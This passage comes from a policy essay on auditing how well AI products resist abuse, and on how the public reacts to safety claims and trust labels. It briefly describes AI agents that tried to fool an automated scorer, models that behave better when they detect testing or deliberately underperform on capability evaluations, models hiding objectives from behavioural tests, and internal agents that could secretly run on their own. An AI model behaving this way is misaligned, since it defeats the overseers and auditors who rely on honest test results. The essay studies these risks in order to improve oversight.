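| 1, limited | weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | several versions of the model, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents | basic failures of safeguards | gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
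| 2, moderate | months; $1 million or more | safeguards in detail, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | negligence; cherry-picked test results | problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | several years; several million dollars a year | all models and their internals, all relevant staff and decisions | most concealment and corner-cutting | very sophisticated deception |
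| 4, very high | continuous; several million dollars a year | tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | deliberate deception, including hidden systems | completely new ways of evading checks |

They call the costs very uncertain, and in January they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

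The levels matter because companies at levels 1 and 3 could both advertise that they had passed an independent audit. A company that hid a weakness could pass at level 1 about as easily as an honest one, since auditors at that level largely take the company's word. The public summary would therefore have to state the level, scope and conclusion of the audit, and the auditor would have to confirm that the summary was fair. Nobody confirmed that Anthropic fairly summarized what government testers thought of Fable's safeguards.

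The proposal also lets companies fix problems before the results are published. This is good for customers, but a clean verdict then wouldn't show how weak the product was when the audit began. An auditor could solve this by publishing how many serious problems the company had to fix.

### What an audit of abuse resistance would inspect

An auditor should run attack tests using her own methods and repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company reported them fairly. She could also switch off one safeguard at a time to find out whether the product depends on a single filter.

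Attack testers need generous access, but an auditor testing account monitoring needs to be treated like an ordinary customer, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, special treatment would spoil the test. The auditor could open ordinary accounts, split a harmful task across them in innocent-looking pieces, and see whether the company noticed. She would need legal protection, because this breaks the company's terms of use. She could also review a random sample of conversations that the company's monitoring had let through. EY's examination of Meta's figures didn't include a check of this kind.

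To check how the company handles reported flaws, an auditor could draw a random sample of reports, including those the company had rejected as out of scope. For each one, she would compare the date of the report with the date of any repair, then try the attack again on the current product.

She would also have to show that customers use the system she tested. Companies run many versions of a model at once, and the most visible one may be the best protected. Even if no model changes, the product's resistance can change when the company loosens a filter, adds a tool or sends some users' requests to a different model. At level 2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the answers of the audited model and the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues also want a verdict to lapse when the facts behind it change. Under that rule, a verdict on Fable's biology filters would have needed a new review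 when Anthropic loosened them in August 2026.

### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that no such test can verify some safety claims. For example, a regulator may want to know that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals a hidden objective during testing gives the same answers as a model without one, so the results are equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1), however long the test lasts.

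Most claims about misuse are easier to test. A criminal can use only what the product gives him, so if it never gives him a harmful answer, its hidden objectives don't help him. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some ability, or to set limits on how well it resists attack. Testers can never prove that no universal jailbreak exists, because they can't try everything, but finding none is more convincing when the attacks are stronger.

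Their argument does apply to misuse if a model can detect tests. A model that refuses more often in tests than in ordinary use would look safer than it is. This is a realistic worry because the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to fool an automated scorer. Auditors can reduce the risk by making test requests resemble real ones and by checking real conversations.

It also applies to tests of what a model could do without safeguards. Companies use these tests to decide how much protection a product needs, so a model that deliberately did badly on them could go on sale with too little protection.

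Seth and Sankarapu also want auditors to examine a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, simple detectors trained on that activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside testers rarely get the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu admit that the methods are immature. They propose a voluntary trial in which the auditor publishes the result even if the company's evidence fails. One claim they would test this way is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, so they evidently think the method could also be useful for assessing resistance to misuse.

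### Tying a test to a model

Secure hardware could prove that a particular test was run on a particular model. Some chips have a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the auditor loads an encrypted test into this area and the company loads its encrypted model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of each, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the score to both fingerprints. The signed statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, the chip can confirm that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

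Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype, but only for a small, compressed model. It ran about 100 times slower than the uncompressed model on a graphics processor, and producing the same amount of text cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal one. Users also have to trust the hardware's supplier, which for the prototype was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.

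A signed score would stop a company from testing one model and selling another, but the test could still be easy. If xAI had used this method for its own jailbreak test of Grok 4.1, the score would have been no more informative.

### Who pays the auditor

Edelman (2006) noted that a certifier paid for each certificate has little reason to turn anyone down. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most obvious incentive to approve, but the auditor may still want the company's business next year. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from advising it before Enron collapsed in scandal.

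AI assessors currently rely on a mix of donations and payments from AI companies. Insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry could pay them instead. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. But Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence about which arrangement works best, and they don't recommend one, except to say that the audited company should not pay for level 3 audits.

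Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has founded a non-profit called AVERI to campaign for independent audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The Decoder reports that some of AVERI's initial $7.5 million came from employees of AI companies. AVERI should disclose such gifts for the same reason an auditor should, even if the donors sincerely want more scrutiny of their employers.

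Edelman also suggested making certifiers liable for their most careless approvals, which would give them a reason to refuse bad applicants. Brundage and colleagues worry that small auditing firms would then avoid the most dangerous systems, which most need an audit.

### Audits already published

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has also published several reviews based on confidential material. Brundage and colleagues count its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first audits at level 1.

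In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of another Anthropic report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," and kept this verdict in an updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

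Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the risk report, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own summary.

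These reviews concern what AI might do on its own, so they don't show how well a product resists abusive customers. OpenAI came closer to an audit of misuse when it asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. They looked mainly at how much harm a determined user could do by retraining the model, which doesn't show how hard it is to get past the safeguards of a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

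METR's criticism of Anthropic is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust a future audit. METR depends on companies like Anthropic for access, but it published an unfavourable verdict. A favourable verdict from METR therefore deserves more weight than a seal from TRUSTe.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. It became the first state to require independent audits of these companies when the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Daniel Didech, one of the law's sponsors, said at the signing that governments build safeguards so "everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe" (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

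The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have relevant expertise and gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

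The audit covers only whether the developer complied with the relevant section of the law. That section requires a written plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, but largely lets the developer decide how strict the plan is, so a company could pass by following a weak one. Like the states' incident-reporting rules, the audit rule leaves out most everyday misuse, such as fraud.

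Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but generally has to describe and justify what it removes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor confirm that the summary is fair and the redactions are reasonable, but the law doesn't require this.

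The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Since the auditor has to check compliance with the whole section, she should examine what the developer tells the public. If a developer announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its biology safeguards, she could ask to see the test records and report whether the announcement was misleading.

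## What non-experts notice and believe

A redacted audit report on a company's website helps the public only if people find it, understand it and draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested how people react to evidence that an AI product resists abuse. The closest studies concern accuracy, privacy or trustworthiness in general, so they apply to misuse only by analogy.

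### What people look for

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of disclosure, such as source citations and independent audits, and said whether a tool they used offered each one. The three groups gave similar importance ratings, averaging 82 to 84 out of 100. But excluding respondents who didn't know, an average of 65% of builders said a given kind of disclosure was available, compared with only 47% of users.

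People were especially likely to miss the disclosures that matter most for judging misuse. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available, compared with 10 to 35 for features that users may see on screen, such as citations. Only 29% of users, but 73% of builders, had heard of or used system cards, the long safety documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed many of their test results.

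The survey measured what people say they want, and people mostly call everything important when they can. Their answers were more revealing when they had to pick just three features. For an everyday question, 12% of users chose a statement of what the system should not be used for, compared with 44% for a health question. None of the 13 features specifically concerned resistance to abuse, so the survey doesn't show how many people care about it.

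*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 American users about the safety of their own data. Fourteen had chosen a product largely because it was popular, and ten of those took its popularity as a sign of better protection. One man reasoned that ChatGPT is so big that if he had a problem, "everybody else will have a problem, too". This is the biscuit advertiser's argument that O'Neill rejected, and it is even weaker as evidence that a product resists misuse, because a popular chatbot also attracts more attackers.

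Fifteen of the 21 interviewees had looked at official documents, but 13 only skimmed them and the other two had an AI model summarise the text. Eight doubted that the available information was credible. One woman felt a little better after reading a privacy policy, although she had not understood all of it and "quickly got bored with it". Four people asked for independent evaluations. There were too few interviews to tell how common these views are, but they show how some people choose a product when they can't judge the evidence.

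### Weak evidence that persuades

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green trustworthiness light. She assigned the colours at random, and described the seven European criteria behind the label but not how well a product had to meet them to earn a green light. Trust, intention to use and willingness to pay all rose from red to green. The evidence that the label affected trust was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor above 10²³¹, though a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence and not the size of the effect. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust.

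*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants read about a fictional AI system, such as one that screens job applications, with or without a certification label. A simple label only certified the system as trustworthy, while a detailed one also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The table gives the average rise on a seven-point scale compared with no label.

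| Experiment | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 128 people, mostly in Germany | simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2: 232 people, mostly in Germany | simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2: the same experiment | detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3: 846 people, nearly all in Britain | detailed | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

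The third experiment deserves the most weight because it had the largest sample, which was meant to represent the British population. Its figures are for low-stakes systems, such as one that recommends music, but the label's effect did not differ significantly for high-stakes ones. Even there, a label raised trust by nearly a point. In the second experiment, the detailed label did better than the simple one, although a list of principles is not evidence that a product meets them.

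People can also trust a claim more because it appears to have evidence, even when that evidence is invalid. In a randomised experiment with 4,927 Americans, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that reference links made people trust AI search answers more, and that broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Citations could well raise trust in a safety announcement in the same way. Amtivo's *Britain's trust problem* reports that 37% of men and 27% of women in a British survey claimed to know a trust mark that the company had made up. Those who felt surest that they could spot a fake were over three times as likely to claim they knew it. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits if people worry about fake marks.

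Most of these researchers want labels to match real quality. But an experiment that only measures whether a label raises trust can't distinguish a good label from a bad one, and TRUSTe's seal might have done very well in such an experiment.

### Good evidence that doesn't persuade

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) measured people's behavior rather than their stated views. They paid 330 participants for correct answers to 30 problems, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants could answer each problem themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some groups saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones.

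A high score therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3, and its usefulness depended on how many of the systems were good. If four in ten were good, choosing a system with a high score raised the chance of getting a good one from 40% to 67%. If one in ten was good, it raised the chance from 10% to 25%.

The score helped people avoid bad systems, enough to make up for a doubling in the number of bad ones, although it helped less when nine in ten were bad. Another group of 30 people also saw a second score, which together with the first identified the good systems with certainty. They avoided the bad systems but handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, so they earned roughly 20% less than they could have. Good evidence was more effective at keeping them away from bad systems than at getting them to rely on good ones. That may be acceptable for abuse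 resistance, where the public benefits most if customers abandon the weakest products.

Disclosing more can also reduce trust, even when the information is favourable. Li and Aral found that people trusted a search tool's answers less when the tool highlighted its confidence in them, whether that confidence was high or low.

The effect of evidence also depends on who provides it. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals for AI systems generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. The experiments by de Almeida and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they had told participants that a specialised foundation and a panel of experts had checked the system, which may have led participants to trust the issuer. If so, a careless audit with an impressive description may persuade more people than a rigorous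 audit by an unknown firm.

None of these experiments directly compared a company's own claim with an independent audit of the same product. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to company self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. They also cite research from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible. Assurances without an audit may add less credibility. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), calling a car's AI "trustworthy" made no significant difference to whether people believed that such systems do not abuse their advantage over users.

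### Whether silence pays

Pfeuffer's participants rated products with no label about the same as those with a yellow light. A company that expected a red light would therefore have done better to avoid the label.

De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less. This result probably differs from Pfeuffer's because these participants read an explicit statement that the second system had not received a label, whereas Pfeuffer's saw only a blank space. People seem to hold a missing label against a company mainly when someone points it out.

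Erlei and colleagues cite similar evidence from food labelling. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier products use them and others often don't. Compulsory labels change what people buy.

None of the experiments tested what happens when a company admits a failure and repairs it. One woman Cao and colleagues interviewed had cut back on ChatGPT after some users' conversations turned up in Google searches, and she began to wonder whether the same would happen with Gemini and Copilot. If many people react as she did, a company's admission could also reduce trust in its rivals, which would slightly reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

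### Relying on someone else

Most people will never read a test report, and they don't need to if someone competent reads it for them. They then have to judge whether that person would have told them if the product were weak, which is easier than judging the product. Six of Cao's 21 interviewees already relied on others by consulting online communities, and three of those six also read articles. One man avoided Grok because of what he had read about how it handles data.

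Journalists can check simple promises themselves, as Reuters did when its reporters asked Grok to undress them in their own photographs. This was possible because X had made a specific promise and anyone could use the product. In the dispute over Fable 5, journalists had to rely on conflicting accounts of a paper that the public could not read. Journalists need a company to make claims precise enough to be proved false and to have outside testers who are free to talk to the press.

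Consumer testers can run the same attacks on several products and publish a comparison. Cao and colleagues suggest finding out whether users would trust organisations such as Consumer Reports, which tests goods for American shoppers. Such a tester would need the same legal protection as an auditor, and the company would need to tell it when safeguards change. On deeper tests, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that more access allows more scrutiny, and that secure facilities can provide that access. It adds that companies and auditors do not yet do everything that is technically possible.

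Insurers need records of incidents, the amount of use that produced them, and repair times to set a price. A company could share these in confidence, as it would with an auditor. But a low premium might not show that a product resists abuse, because insurers price the claims they expect to pay. If victims of AI-assisted fraud rarely sue the developer, a product that helps fraudsters could still be cheap to insure.

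Courts can force a company to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath, but they are slow. The New Mexico judgment against Meta in August 2026 relied partly on an internal study from 2019. Judges need the company's test records and dated copies of its public statements, with nothing deleted or altered. Companies also have a reason to keep these records. Brundage and colleagues point out that a favourable audit could help clear a responsible company in a lawsuit.

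Food hygiene ratings show how simple the final message can be. An inspector examines the kitchen, and customers see a number from 0 to 5 on the door. In Amtivo's survey, 34% of British adults said they had relied on a hygiene rating for an important decision, more than had relied on any other mark. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that prominent hygiene grades made restaurants cleaner and sent customers to the better ones. They also cite evidence from health care that public report cards led some providers to select patients by risk. An AI company could similarly improve a published safety score by making its product refuse harmless questions.

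### A half-page statement

A company could summarise one outside test in half a page that both customers and journalists could use. An invented company might publish this:

> From 3 to 28 August 2026, Harrow Lane Testing tried to make version 4.2 of our assistant help with fraud. Six specialists spent 900 hours on it. We paid a fixed fee and could not stop them from publishing their findings. They found two methods that each worked on at least 40 of 50 test requests. The one they found faster took 11 hours. The same team had needed 40 minutes to break version 4.1. We repaired the first flaw in three days and the second in 16. On 20 September, Harrow Lane tried both methods on version 4.3, which is now on sale. The first failed every time, but the second still worked on four requests. The test did not cover hacking, weapons or voice calls. Harrow Lane's full report is on its website.

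The studies support some parts of this format much better than others:

| Part | Support from studies of how people react |
|---|---|
| Named tester | Some: Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal helped among people who trusted its issuer |
| Date and version | Very little: three people told Cao and colleagues that companies communicate changes badly |
| Effort spent | None |
| Failures found | Mixed: Smith and colleagues found that users want to know a system's limits when the stakes are high, but a red light lowered trust in Pfeuffer's experiment |
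| Fixes and retest | None |
| Short length | Some: a single score improved decisions in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues |

The parts of the statement with the least support are the ones that make it informative. A company with a weak product could also hire a named tester and publish half a page, but it would have to report that the tester broke the product in ten minutes or that the repair failed. An undated press report from the first five days of Anthropic's public demo would still look like good news.

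Few customers will know whether 11 hours is a lot. The comparison with version 4.1 helps, and a comparison with rival products would help more if the same team had attacked them all. A price in dollars might be easier to remember, but it would need the same comparison.

The tester's name is the easiest part to abuse. If many people claim to recognise a made-up trust mark, they may also accept a made-up testing company. Even if hardly any customers follow the link to the tester's own website, a journalist can use it to check that the tester is real and that the summary matches its report.

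Researchers could test the format by writing one statement for a well-protected product and another for a badly protected one, with the same layout and tester. They would show each participant one of the two statements, a bare company claim, or nothing, then ask how much they trusted the product and whether they would choose it over a rival. The format would work if people trusted the well-protected product much more than the badly protected one, but would fail if it raised trust in both equally.
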